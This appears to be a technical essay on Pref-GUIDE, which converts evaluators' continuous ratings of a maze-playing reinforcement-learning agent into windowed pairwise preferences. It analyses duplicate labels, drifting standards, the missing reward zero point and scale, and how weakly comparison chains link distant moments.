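Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 clips. This rate fits the training statistics in the CREW paper, where Zhang and colleagues list 1,200 updates of the DDPG agent for each ten-minute maze task and 600 for five minutes of Bowling.

A window of 10 clips can start at any of the first 1,191 clips. With 45 pairs in each window, the program produces

1,191 × 45 = 53,595 labels

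for one evaluator in one maze task. Five minutes of Bowling would give 591 windows and 26,595 labels.

Most of these labels are copies. The first window covers clips 1 to 10 and the second covers clips 2 to 11, so they share nine clips and the 36 pairs among them. Only the nine pairs that include clip 11 are new. Each later window also adds just nine pairs, which makes

45 + 1,190 × 9 = 10,755 distinct pairs

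in total. On average, the training data contain each pair about five times. Even so, the distinct pairs make up only 1.5 percent of the 719,400 that the program could form by comparing every clip with every other clip in the session.

Separate blocks of ten clips would avoid the copies and produce 5,400 labels, but clips in different blocks would never be compared, even when they were only half a second apart. Since a preference label depends only on the difference between two scores, the labels would not show whether the clips in one block were generally better than those in another. With a moving window, each clip away from the ends of the stream is compared with the nine clips before it and the nine after it, so a chain of comparisons connects the whole session.

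### Close neighbours count most

The number of copies depends on how far apart the clips are. Two neighbouring clips share nine windows, and two clips nine steps apart share only one. The program repeats a pair k steps apart 10 − k times, except near the beginning and end of the stream, where fewer windows are available.

| Steps apart | Seconds apart | Copies of each pair | Share of all labels |
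|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 8 | 17.8% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7 | 15.6% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 6 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 11.1% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 4 | 8.9% |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3 | 6.7% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2 | 4.4% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 1 | 2.2% |

More than half the labels compare clips at most 1.5 seconds apart, and the average gap is about 1.8 seconds. Pref-GUIDE therefore compares clips that are closer together than a five-second window suggests. Using each distinct pair once would give every gap in the table about 11 percent of the labels.

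Ji and Chen do not discuss this weighting, which follows from moving the window one clip at a time. It fits their premise, since an evaluator's standard has less time to change in half a second than in four and a half. But close neighbours also tend to be the least informative pairs, and many are probably ties because the agent and the cursor have barely moved.

Neighbouring clips in Pref-GUIDE may share images. If each three-image clip starts one image after the previous one, clips one step apart share two images and clips two steps apart share one. About 38 percent of the labels would then compare clips that share images.

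Copying a pair has the same effect on the total loss as multiplying its loss by the number of copies. The program could therefore store each of the 10,755 distinct pairs once with a weight, and researchers could choose the weights deliberately.

### The labels are not independent judgements

Ji and Chen present reusing feedback as an advantage because it creates more training data. It does give the network many comparisons for each clip, but all 53,595 labels come from the same 1,200 ratings. Within a window without ties, the ranking of the ten clips determines all 45 labels, and the nine comparisons between adjacent clips in that ranking are enough to work out the other 36.

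An error in one rating is likewise repeated across many labels. A clip in the middle of the stream belongs to ten windows and is paired with nine other clips in each, so its rating affects 90 labels. If the evaluator's mouse slips at that moment, many of those labels may be wrong, whereas the mistakes in 90 separate human comparisons would not all come from one slip. A single slip does little damage, because the 90 labels are only about 0.17 percent of the total. The greater danger is treating the 53,595 labels as that many human decisions and becoming too confident in what the model has learned.

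The copies can also make tests of the reward model misleading. Researchers often test a model on a held-out fifth of their data. If they chose that fifth at random here, more than 95 percent of the test labels would have an identical copy in the training data, and the model could score well by remembering them. A better test would hold out whole stretches of the session and exclude any pair with one segment in the held-out data and the other in the training data. GUIDE held out complete trajectories for this purpose. Ji and Chen do not say how they checked their reward models for overfitting or when they stopped training them.

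### Windows that cross from one attempt into the next

In the maze tasks, each attempt, or episode, lasts at most 15 seconds, which is 30 clips. The printed algorithm moves through the stream without checking where episodes end, so in a full-length episode, a window that starts at any of the last nine clips runs into the next episode.

A window that crosses a boundary still contains many pairs of clips from the same episode. Only 165 of the 1,350 labels per full-length episode, or about 12 percent, compare clips from different episodes. This share grows as the agent improves, because successful episodes end early. If the agent always finds the treasure after six seconds, each episode has 12 clips. Nine of every 12 windows then cross a boundary, and the share rises to about 31 percent.

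These comparisons satisfy the assumption of a stable standard, since the ratings are less than five seconds apart, but the agent's situation has changed completely. Suppose an evaluator gives +0.8 as the agent reaches the treasure and +0.1 two seconds later, when the agent has started again in a mostly hidden maze and it is too early to judge. The label correctly records that the evaluator liked the earlier clip more. It may teach the reward model that being near a treasure is good, but it contains no information about which way the agent should go at the start.

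Removing these pairs would take only one extra condition, that both clips come from the same episode. This would not solve the problem entirely, because situations also change within an episode. The released code may already check that both clips share an episode. *Pref-GUIDE Dataset* (Ji, 2025) lists a public code repository where researchers can see how the program handles episode boundaries.

### One reward model for each evaluator

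The program converts each evaluator's stream separately, and Ji and Chen train a separate reward model on each set of labels, so 50 evaluators require 50 models per task. No label compares one person's rating with another's, so it doesn't matter if one evaluator's +0.2 means the same as another's +0.6. However, each model learns from only ten minutes of one person's ratings, including that person's mistakes and lapses of attention.

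Ji and Chen describe the models as rather small and the extra training burden as minimal, but do not specify the network's layers. In GUIDE's regression model, Zhang and colleagues processed the images with three convolutional layers, which the model shared with the networks that choose and evaluate actions, and then added three ordinary layers used only by the regression model. If Pref-GUIDE reuses this design, its reward models differ from GUIDE's mainly in the labels and the loss. Otherwise, some of the difference in the agents' performance could come from the network design. The code repository should also show which design Pref-GUIDE uses.

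Once a reward model is trained, Ji and Chen resume training the agent from a checkpoint saved at the end of the human phase. The checkpoint contains the agent's network weights, the state of the training algorithm and the replay buffer, which stores past experience that the agent keeps learning from.

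## Which changes of standard do local comparisons remove?

If an evaluator's standard holds steady within each window, as Ji and Chen assume, comparing neighbouring clips removes any change that raises or lowers all the ratings together, or that stretches or compresses their scale. A change in which behaviour the evaluator prefers stays in the labels, so it can affect the reward model and the resumed training.

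### A model of a moving standard

Suppose every clip has a true worth u, and the evaluator's rating at time t is

f = g_t(u) + noise

Here g_t is the standard at that moment, a rule that turns worth into a position on the scale. GUIDE's regression model treats this rule as fixed for the whole session. Pref-GUIDE requires the rule to be increasing, so that a better clip gets a higher rating, and to stay nearly the same for five seconds. The rule can change freely between windows.

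The table shows how two clips in the same window would be rated under six standards, ignoring noise. The first clip is worth 0.2 and the second 0.6. The no-preference margin is 0.1, as in Pref-GUIDE.

| Standard | Rule | First clip | Second clip | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | u | 0.20 | 0.60 | Second is better |
| Lower level | u − 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.10 | Second is better |
| Narrower scale | 0.5 × u | 0.10 | 0.30 | Second is better |
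| Curved (hard to impress) | u² | 0.04 | 0.36 | Second is better |
| Very narrow scale | 0.2 × u | 0.04 | 0.12 | Tie |
| Reversed | 0.8 − u | 0.60 | 0.20 | First is better |

Changes of level don't change any labels. Changes of scale or curvature can't reverse a preference, but they can turn one into a tie, because the margin stays at 0.1 even when the evaluator uses little of the scale. The ends of the scale can also produce ties, because an evaluator who has already given +1 can't rate the next clip higher. Only the last rule produces a wrong preference, since it gives better clips lower ratings.

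### How far the standard can move within a window

A real standard probably moves a little even in five seconds. The simplest case is an additive standard, in which the evaluator adds some amount b to every rating, depending on how generous they feel at the time. With e for the noise, the difference between two ratings is

f(A) − f(B) = [u(A) − u(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

where b(A) is the evaluator's generosity when rating clip A. Without a margin, the label is certain to be right if

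|u(A) − u(B)| > |b(A) − b(B)| + |e(A) − e(B)|

The preference label is guaranteed to be correct only if the difference in worth between the two clips is larger than the movement of the standard between them plus the difference in noise. The label can still be correct when the difference in worth is smaller, because the movement and the noise may cancel or happen to favour the better clip.

A margin δ makes a correct preference harder to guarantee, because the difference in worth must then exceed the disturbances by at least δ. It also makes a wrong preference less likely, because the disturbances must exceed the difference in worth by at least δ to cause one. Smaller errors produce a tie at worst.

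Suppose an evaluator's generosity falls steadily from +0.4 to −0.4 over ten minutes. In the 4.5 seconds between the first and last clips of a window, it falls by only 0.006. Drift this slow could never produce a wrong preference by itself. If the program instead compared the first and last clips of the session, generosity would have fallen by 0.8 between them, and the program would record the first clip as better even if the last were worth 0.7 more.

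Local comparisons also limit the damage from a sudden change. If the evaluator loses patience and starts rating every clip 0.8 lower, only pairs with one clip from before the drop and one from after it are affected. There are 45 such pairs, which the moving window turns into 165 labels, or 0.3 percent of the 53,595 labels from a ten-minute session. Most of the affected labels will wrongly favour the earlier clip. A regression model would have to fit two inconsistent sets of ratings, all those before the drop and all those after it.

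### Why regression can rank two behaviours the wrong way round

A changing standard can bias a regression model's predictions as well as make them less precise. Suppose exploring is worth 0.3 and heading for the goal is worth 0.6. The evaluator adds 0.4 to every rating in the first half of the session and subtracts 0.4 in the second half, while the agent gradually learns to head for the goal.

| Half of the session | Rating for exploring | Rating for heading for the goal | Share of clips spent exploring |
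|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Second | −0.1 | 0.2 | 10% |

With equal amounts of data from each half, the average ratings are

- exploring: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.62
- heading for the goal: 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

A regression model that can't distinguish the two halves will predict these averages and so score exploring higher, although the evaluator rated heading for the goal higher in both halves. Exploring has the higher average only because most of it took place while the evaluator was generous. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups of data can reverse a pattern that holds within every group.

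Converting the ratings to pairwise preferences avoids the mistake because, in both halves of the session, the goal is rated 0.3 higher than the other behaviour whenever a window contains both. Windows with only one of the behaviours produce ties.

The reversal depends on the standard and the agent's behaviour changing together. Let c be the amount the evaluator adds in the first half and subtracts in the second, and let q be the share of exploring in the first half, with 1 − q in the second. The average for exploring is then 0.3 + c(2q − 1), and the average for the goal is 0.6 − c(2q − 1). Regression ranks them wrongly when

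2c(2q − 1) > 0.3

If the agent explored equally often in both halves, q would be 0.5 and both averages would be correct, however much the standard changed. When c is 0.4, the ranking reverses once q exceeds about 0.69. When q is 0.9, the ranking reverses once c exceeds about 0.19. It is quite plausible for behaviour and standards to change together, because an agent in training is supposed to change its behaviour and evaluators may raise their standards as it improves.

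In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a more favourable result for regression. They study *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the model's input, such as the date of a comparison. They prove that least-squares regression converges to an item's average worth across the hidden contexts, and they regard this as a graceful way to fail. However, their model draws the context independently of the item. In a training session the hidden context is the time, which is not independent of the item because exploring and heading for the goal tend to occur at different times.

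### When the preference itself reverses

The example above fits Ji and Chen's description of evaluators who first reward exploration and later penalise it. The rating for exploring falls from 0.7 to −0.1, but the evaluator rates heading for the goal higher throughout. The description also fits an evaluator who at first prefers exploring to heading for the goal and later changes their mind. The two evaluators can give exploring the same ratings, but they differ in how they rate heading for the goal early on.

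Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use a version of the Bradley-Terry model that makes the difference clear. They let the score depend on time as well as on the item:

P(A over B at time t) = exp(r(A, t)) / (exp(r(A, t)) + exp(r(B, t)))

If the score is the clip's worth plus a general level, r(A, t) = u(A) + b(t), the level appears in every term and cancels, but an effect of time that differs between the two clips does not. Son and colleagues, who work with language models and simulated changes of preference, give recent comparisons more weight. They note that a model that doesn't account for time treats real changes of preference as label noise.

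Pref-GUIDE's reward model has no time input, so contradictory labels push its scores in opposite directions. If half the labels favour exploring and half favour the goal, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. If 70 percent favour the goal, the loss is lowest when the goal's score is higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The model then gives the goal a 70 percent chance of being preferred, as it would for an evaluator who always preferred the goal but mislabelled three comparisons in ten.

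The preference that most labels express may not be the one the evaluator held for longest, or holds now, because only windows that contain both behaviours produce labels about which is better. Suppose the evaluator prefers exploring in the first half of the session and pursuing the goal in the second. The agent explores 90 percent of the time in the first half and 2 percent in the second, with the behaviours scattered at random. About 18 percent of pairs in the first half then mix the two behaviours, compared with 4 percent in the second, so about 82 percent of the relevant labels would express the evaluator's old preference. The evaluator has few chances to express the new preference because the agent has nearly stopped exploring.

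Labels also ignore how strong each preference was. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model with hidden context ranks items by *Borda count*, the average probability that an item beats the others. Their proof assumes that pairs come uniformly from all the items, which is not true of a moving window, but an example with two behaviours shows the danger. If exploring is ahead by 0.2 in 60 percent of the comparisons and the goal is ahead by 0.6 in the other 40 percent, the goal is ahead by 0.12 on average, but the labels favour exploring by 60 to 40. Regression would rank the two correctly, provided both behaviours were equally common in each period.

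Many changes probably fall between a change of level and a full reversal. For example, an evaluator who rates clips on exploration and progress towards the goal might give exploration 80 percent of the weight at first and 20 percent later.

| Clip | Exploration | Progress | Early rating | Late rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches a new corridor | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Heads for the treasure | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
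| Stays where it is | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The order of the first two clips reverses, but both always rank above the third because they are better on each criterion. In this case, Pref-GUIDE's labels would reliably train the agent not to stand still but give it inconsistent guidance on when to stop exploring.

The GUIDE recordings could help show which kind of change is more common. Researchers could train one reward model on the labels from the first half of a session and another on those from the second half, then compare how the two rank the same clips. Changes of level or scale should leave the rankings similar, while a reversal should change how exploring ranks against heading for the goal. Small datasets would cause some differences anyway, so researchers should also train one model on the odd minutes and another on the even minutes as a baseline.

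### Feedback that depends on the agent's habits

The virtual-dog experiment suggested that people may rate an action against what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of the agent's usual behaviour from state s. When two actions in the same state are compared, V cancels, so local comparisons remove this kind of drift just as they remove a change of level. But an agent in a maze keeps moving, so two clips in a window usually begin in different states, and V may not cancel.

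The following example uses the treasure maze's rewards (−1 per step and +10 for the treasure) without discounting. The dead end is one step from a junction, and the agent tends to linger there.

| Step | Environment reward | Q | V | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the dead end from the junction, four steps from the treasure | −1 | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Turns back from the dead end at once | −1 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
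| Moves towards the treasure, two steps away, as usual | −1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

An evaluator who gave feedback in this way would rate turning back above moving towards the treasure, because turning back was a greater improvement on the agent's usual behaviour. The resulting label would not match the immediate rewards, which are equal, or the long-term prospects, which are better near the treasure.

People who compare clips directly also seem to judge decisions rather than add up rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two explanations of such choices. The usual one is *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within a clip. Their alternative is *regret*, the amount by which the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones:

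regret = the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps of the clip

The asterisks mean that the agent acts optimally afterwards. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, because only the second has received a penalty so far. The second has the lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

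Knox and colleagues tested both explanations on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had learned the rewards of a delivery game as dollar amounts. The regret model predicted the choices modestly better, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also describes a third model, based on the change in expected return, and cites 2022 research in which both this model and regret fit human preferences better than partial return did.

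Regret measures behaviour against a fixed standard, the best possible behaviour, whereas the advantage in MacGlashan and colleagues' model changes as the agent improves. Both create the same problem for Pref-GUIDE because the network may learn how good a decision was, while the training algorithm treats the network's output as a reward to add up over time.

This mistake can be harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) shows that an agent can use the exact optimal advantage as its reward and still learn the best policy. The best action in every state then scores 0 and all others score less, so the agent can't gain by taking a bad step now to score better later. The maze example is also safe as long as the numbers are exact. Entering the dead end and turning back scores −5 + 3 = −2, which is the reward actually lost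 by wasting two steps.

Preference labels can't guarantee that safety, because adding a constant to every score leaves all the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Suppose the network places every score 2.5 points too high. The trip into the dead end and back then scores −2.5 + 5.5 = +3. Even after the environment's penalty of 2 points, the agent gains 1 point per round trip, so it does better by circling for a while before collecting the treasure. MacGlashan and colleagues mention earlier studies in which agents that treated human feedback as reward fell into such *positive reward cycles*. GUIDE's regression model is less prone to an arbitrary constant because the ratings fix its zero point, although a generous evaluator can still set it too high.

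Knox and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such loops in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using simulated preferences based on regret. They compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in 75 runs. They had correctly predicted the better method in 73 of these, based on whether the agent could find a loop with a positive total and whether the task called for finishing.

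One partial remedy is to include clips from after an episode has ended and give them a reward of 0, which fixes the zero point of the scale. GUIDE's evaluators rated only live behaviour, so researchers would have to add such clips afterwards. Another partial remedy is to choose the highest-scoring action, as TAMER does, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which action scores highest. Ji and Chen do not discuss how they fix the zero point, which matters in both maze tasks because a successful agent ends the episode early.

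Advantage feedback can work well with a learner designed for it. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) prove that a variant of the COACH algorithm converges under three kinds of feedback: immediate reward (which they say human trainers do not typically give), agreement with the trainer's intended policy, and advantage over the agent's current policy. In the advantage case, the trainer always rates the agent against its current policy. But in Pref-GUIDE's second phase, the agent learns from ratings that may have been made against its earlier policies.

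### When the yardstick follows the previous moment

Local comparisons work because standards are supposed to change slowly. Contrast with the previous moment breaks that assumption, since the yardstick then moves with every clip. Suppose an evaluator subtracts a fraction k of the previous clip's worth from each rating:

f(now) = u(now) − k × u(before)

If three consecutive clips are worth 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the second gets a rating of 0.5 − 0.1k and the third gets 0.6 − 0.5k. The third clip is the best, but it gets a lower rating than the second if k is above 0.25. When k reaches 0.5, the gap reaches the margin of 0.1, and the program records a wrong preference. A shorter window would not help, because the error already affects neighbouring clips, and the moving window copies those pairs most often.

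The opposite tendency, in which each rating is pulled towards the previous one, can cause the same problem. Suppose an evaluator's cursor is at +0.8 and moves only halfway to its target between ratings. The evaluator wants to give the next clip −0.5 and the one after that −0.3. The recorded values are 0.15 and −0.075, so the program labels the worse clip as better even though the evaluator's judgement was steady.

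### Random noise

Subtracting two ratings removes errors that they share. If each rating also has its own independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in their difference has standard deviation √2 × σ, about 1.4 times as large, whether the clips are half a second or nine minutes apart.

The next table assumes normally distributed errors with σ = 0.1, a constant standard and a margin of 0.1.

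| Difference in worth | Correct preference | Tie | Wrong preference | Wrong preference without a margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 49% | 14% | 36% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 42% | 8% | 24% |
| 0.30 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% | 2% |

The margin turns most of the wrong labels into ties, but it also does this to many correct ones. Correct labels are lost most often when the difference between two clips is small, and small differences are likely to be common among clips half a second apart. A narrower scale causes more of these losses if the evaluator's rating errors are as large as before, because the differences between ratings shrink while the errors do not.

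Converting ratings to preferences has no advantage over regression when an evaluator's standard is constant and the errors are random. Both methods reduce random errors by averaging over many similar clips, but regression does so without first subtracting one noisy rating from another. The conversion does help with errors that last longer than a window. If a distracted evaluator rates everything 0.2 too low for half a minute, most comparisons within that period remain correct, whereas a regression model would learn from about sixty ratings that are all too low.

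## What is lost by comparing only neighbouring moments?

Comparing neighbouring clips protects the labels from most shifts in an evaluator's standard, but it discards information that a regression model keeps. The labels don't show how much better one clip was than another, or whether either was good in absolute terms. They connect the second minute of a session with the ninth only indirectly, and they are sensitive to mistakes in matching ratings to clips.

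### The size of a difference

As the window of four clips showed, a preference label omits the size of the difference, so gaps of 0.11 and 1.5 produce the same label.

Losing the size of the differences between ratings can change what the agent does, because the agent adds up rewards over many steps. Suppose an evaluator rates a confident step 0.60, a hesitant step 0.45 and a step into a trap −0.90. The hesitant step is rated 0.15 below the confident one, and the trap 1.50 below, which is ten times as far. The labels contain only the order. If each kind of step appears equally often, training puts the hesitant step's score halfway between the other two, so the trap is only twice as far below the confident step as the hesitant step is. Suppose the agent then has to choose between three hesitant steps and one step into the trap followed by two confident ones. The three hesitant steps have the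 higher total rating (1.35 against 0.30), but the path through the trap has the higher total learned score.

Repeated comparisons can restore some of the lost information. When ratings are noisy, a small difference sometimes produces a tie or the wrong label, while a large one almost never does. The Bradley-Terry model uses these frequencies to estimate the size of the difference. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove that the error from comparisons shrinks at the same rate as the error from numerical scores, apart from a constant factor, even though each comparison yields at most one bit.

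Their proof assumes independent comparisons and a known limit on how far apart the scores can be. Without the limit, the error could be arbitrarily large, because very large differences appear only as very small probabilities. The same problem arises in Pref-GUIDE. If rating errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.5 gives the right label 99.8 percent of the time, so a gap of 1.5 would produce almost the same labels.

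### The missing zero point

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) studies which reward functions cannot be told apart even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result, such as the same best policy.

Preference labels fail this test in a task with episodes. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the labels, but the earlier dead-end example showed that it can reward an agent for going in circles. An agent can also exploit a constant by waiting or by ending the episode early.

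In a hypothetical maze with GUIDE's rewards, each step gives −1 and reaching the treasure, ten steps away, gives +10. Unlike GUIDE's mazes, this one also has a pit one step away that ends the episode with a penalty of 5. The table shows the total undiscounted reward if the reward model gives every step the same score.

| Constant per step | Treasure after 10 steps | Treasure after 28 steps | Pit after 1 step | Best choice |
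|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −18 | −6 | Go straight to the treasure |
| +1.5 | 15 | 24 | −4.5 | Delay, then take the treasure |
| −1 | −10 | −46 | −7 | Jump into the pit |

All three constants fit the preference labels equally well. GUIDE's discount of 0.99 per step would change the totals but not the best choice in any row.

GUIDE's mazes have no pit, so a negative constant would mostly make the agent hurry. A positive constant is more dangerous, because the agent could wait beside the treasure until just before the 15-second limit. With GUIDE's discount, waiting increases the agent's return once the learned reward for it exceeds about 1.1 per step. Human ratings never exceed 1, so a regression model that stays within their range can't cause this failure.

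The harm comes from the fact that episodes end. Skalse and colleagues build on *potential shaping*, a change to the reward that never alters the best policy:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount and Φ is any function of the state that equals 0 in terminal states, where the episode is over. If Φ equals a constant k everywhere, it adds (γ − 1)k to the reward at each step. With γ = 0.99 and k = −150, that is +1.5 per step, so a constant of this size would be harmless in a task that never ended. In a maze, Φ must be 0 once the agent has the treasure, so it can't equal −150 everywhere, and this argument doesn't show that the constant is harmless.

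Researchers can always choose a zero point by convention. Shah and colleagues require the scores to sum to zero, which makes them unique but does not recover what the evaluator considers neutral. If the average clip scores zero, an agent that behaves better than average earns a positive learned reward on every step, which gives it an incentive to prolong the episode. It would be better to tie the scale to something in the task, such as the success threshold used in some work on robot reward sketches.

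### The missing scale

The version of the Bradley-Terry model that Shah and colleagues use contains a noise parameter σ:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / σ))

Doubling σ and all the scores gives the same probabilities, so the labels can't determine the scale of the scores. Ji and Chen's formula has no σ, which is the same as setting σ to 1. The learned difference in score between two kinds of behaviour then depends on how consistently the labels favour one of them.

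| Labels that favour the better behaviour | Learned difference per step | Steps needed to outweigh the +10 for the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.8 | 13 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 2 |

Scale would not matter if the learned score were the agent's only reward, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. But GUIDE adds the score to the environment reward, so the scale determines how much the evaluator's opinion counts relative to the treasure reward. An evaluator with a steady hand could have far more influence than one with a shaky hand, even if both cared equally about every behaviour. In GUIDE's regression, by contrast, the ratings limit the difference in score to about 2 per step.

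Ji and Chen do not describe how they normalise the reward model's output or weight it against the environment reward. But their algorithm for Pref-GUIDE Voting applies the no-preference margin, 5 percent of the feedback range, to differences between the models' scores. That makes sense only if the scores cover roughly the same range as the feedback, perhaps because the network's last layer limits them or the program rescales them afterwards. Readers could check this in the code repository Ji lists.

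Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) address the problem explicitly in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a reward model on 350 human comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, penalising large scores and abrupt changes between steps. They then normalised the learned reward and the environment reward, and multiplied the learned reward by a small weight.

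| Weight of the learned reward | Success without the penalty | Success with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 0.2 | 65.0% | 81.7% |

In a separate comparison, robots trained on the environment reward alone succeeded 67.5 percent of the time, so preferences without the penalty brought no clear benefit. The evidence is limited, with about 30 test runs per method in four scenes. The penalty also has two effects, and since normalisation should remove simple differences of scale, the smoother rewards may explain much of the gain.

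### Distant moments and chains of comparisons

Regression puts every clip on one scale. Pref-GUIDE never compares a clip from the second minute with one from the ninth, so their relative scores have to come from a chain of overlapping windows. This matters because the agent's old and new behaviours often appear at different times, and the reward model has to score the better ones higher.

Statisticians describe such data as a *comparison graph*, in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items that someone has compared. Shah and colleagues assume that the graph is connected, with no isolated groups of items. The moving window meets this condition, but clips far apart in time are linked only through a long chain of comparisons.

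Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, measure the strength of the connections by treating the graph as an electrical circuit in which each line is a 1-ohm resistor. The *effective resistance* between two items is the resistance a meter would show between them.

The analogy works because the variances of errors combine in the same way as resistances. If the only link between A and C runs through B, the estimate of their difference is the sum of two estimates, and the variances add like resistances in series. Averaging independent routes reduces the variance, just as connecting resistors in parallel reduces resistance. Hendrickx and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of each pair, the error grows with the square root of the resistance, apart from logarithmic factors and a dependence on how unequal the items are.

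For Pref-GUIDE, suppose that each of the 1,200 clips in a ten-minute session is a separate item, compared with every clip up to nine steps away. In the middle of the session, one line of length 1 crosses any given gap between neighbouring clips, along with two of length 2, and so on up to nine of length 9. A line of length k also has k times the voltage across it. Together, the lines therefore carry

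1² + 2² + ... + 9² = 285

times as much current as a single chain of one-step resistors would. The resistance from the first clip to the last is about 1,199 / 285 = 4.2 ohms, or 4.4 with an allowance for the sparser connections at the two ends. If the program compared every pair, it would be 2 / 1,200, or about 0.0017 ohms. Taking square roots, the error in the difference between the first and last clips would be about 50 times as large with the moving window.

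Much of that gap exists because comparing every pair uses 67 times as many pairs. If the program instead spread the same 10,755 pairs at random over the session, each clip would have about 18 partners and the typical resistance would be about 0.12 ohms. The moving window's error would still be six times as large as the error with random pairs. Shah and colleagues find more generally that, for a fixed number of comparisons, a sparse graph without bottlenecks has the same error rate as a complete graph, whereas a simple chain does worse as the number of items grows.

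Chains of comparisons also rely on the Bradley-Terry formula to turn win rates into distances. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that, under weaker assumptions, a connected graph may not be enough even with unlimited data. The problem arises when a large share of the items have never been compared with one another. In Pref-GUIDE, taking every tenth clip gives such a group, 120 clips with no direct comparisons among them. If A and C both beat B by unknown margins, the order of A and C remains unknown.

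The resistance figures are a guide to how weakly the labels connect distant moments, and can't predict Pref-GUIDE's actual error. Hendrickx and colleagues assume independent comparisons, whereas all of Pref-GUIDE's labels come from the same 1,200 ratings. If the program kept the sizes of the differences, the errors in the intermediate ratings would cancel exactly along a chain:

(f(A) − f(B)) + (f(B) − f(C)) = f(A) − f(C)

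Because of this cancellation, a model fitted to those differences would reproduce the original ratings, including the drift, if it could score each clip independently. Turning the differences into labels blurs the drift but doesn't reliably remove it. Local comparisons counter drift largely because the reward model has no time input, so it must give similar clips similar scores regardless of when they occur.

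The same property creates shortcuts through the graph. If clips 100 and 1,100 look identical, the network gives them the same score, as if a wire joined them. That single wire would reduce the resistance between the first and last clips from 4.4 to roughly 1 ohm, and a session in a maze probably contains many such pairs. However, these shortcuts introduce errors when similar-looking clips deserve different ratings, as in the earlier corridor example.

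### Similar clips and misjudged delays

Neighbouring clips tend to look alike, so a preference between them may depend on a small visible difference. When Ji and Chen looked for inconsistent ratings, they kept the matched clips far apart "to avoid temporal similarity", but the clips in each of their training pairs are never more than nine steps apart.

The network may also learn from the wrong difference between clips. In the maze tasks, the agent's view records the area it has explored, so within an episode the later clip always shows at least as much explored area as the earlier one. If ratings tend to rise as the agent nears the treasure, the network could learn to reward a larger explored area instead of a good approach to the treasure.

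Comparing neighbours also makes the timing of the feedback more important. Zhang and colleagues shift all maze feedback back by one second. If an evaluator takes two seconds to respond, every rating belongs to behaviour two clips earlier, which is a fifth of the window.

Suppose an agent alternates every ten seconds between wandering and heading for the goal, and such an evaluator always rates heading for the goal higher. Each ten-second period contains 20 clips, and the delay attaches the wrong rating to the first two. As a result, 10 percent of the ratings used to train a regression model are wrong.

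Misplaced ratings affect the preference labels much more, because the program records a preference only when a window contains a change in rating, and the misplaced ratings are all next to those changes. Each switch in behaviour produces 165 preference labels, counting the copies from overlapping windows. In 81 of them, or 49 percent, the two clips show the same behaviour and should have tied. Another 81 real preferences are recorded as ties. With a window of 20 clips, about 27 percent of the preference labels would be wrong.

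Brief actions can even produce reversed labels. If a good turn lasts two clips, the praise for it goes to the next two, and the program records that the agent did better after the turn than during it. Regression would produce the same error.

Some evidence suggests that timing matters. Zhang and colleagues report that evaluators with better scores on the reflex test tended to train better agents in Hide and Seek, and suggest that faster responses matched the feedback to behaviour more closely. That finding concerns GUIDE, and timing could have a larger effect on Pref-GUIDE. Researchers could test this by shifting the recorded feedback half a second or a second in either direction and retraining both kinds of reward model.

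### How long should the window be?

A longer window connects distant moments better and is less sensitive to small timing errors, but it gives the evaluator's standard more time to change. The next table assumes the standard moves steadily by 1.0, half of GUIDE's scale, over ten minutes. The resistances are approximate and again treat every clip as a separate item.

| Clips in the window | Duration | Largest movement of the standard | Distinct pairs | Resistance from first to last clip |
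|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 seconds | 0.0075 | 10,755 | 4.4 ohms |
| 20 | 10 seconds | 0.016 | 22,610 | 0.6 ohms |
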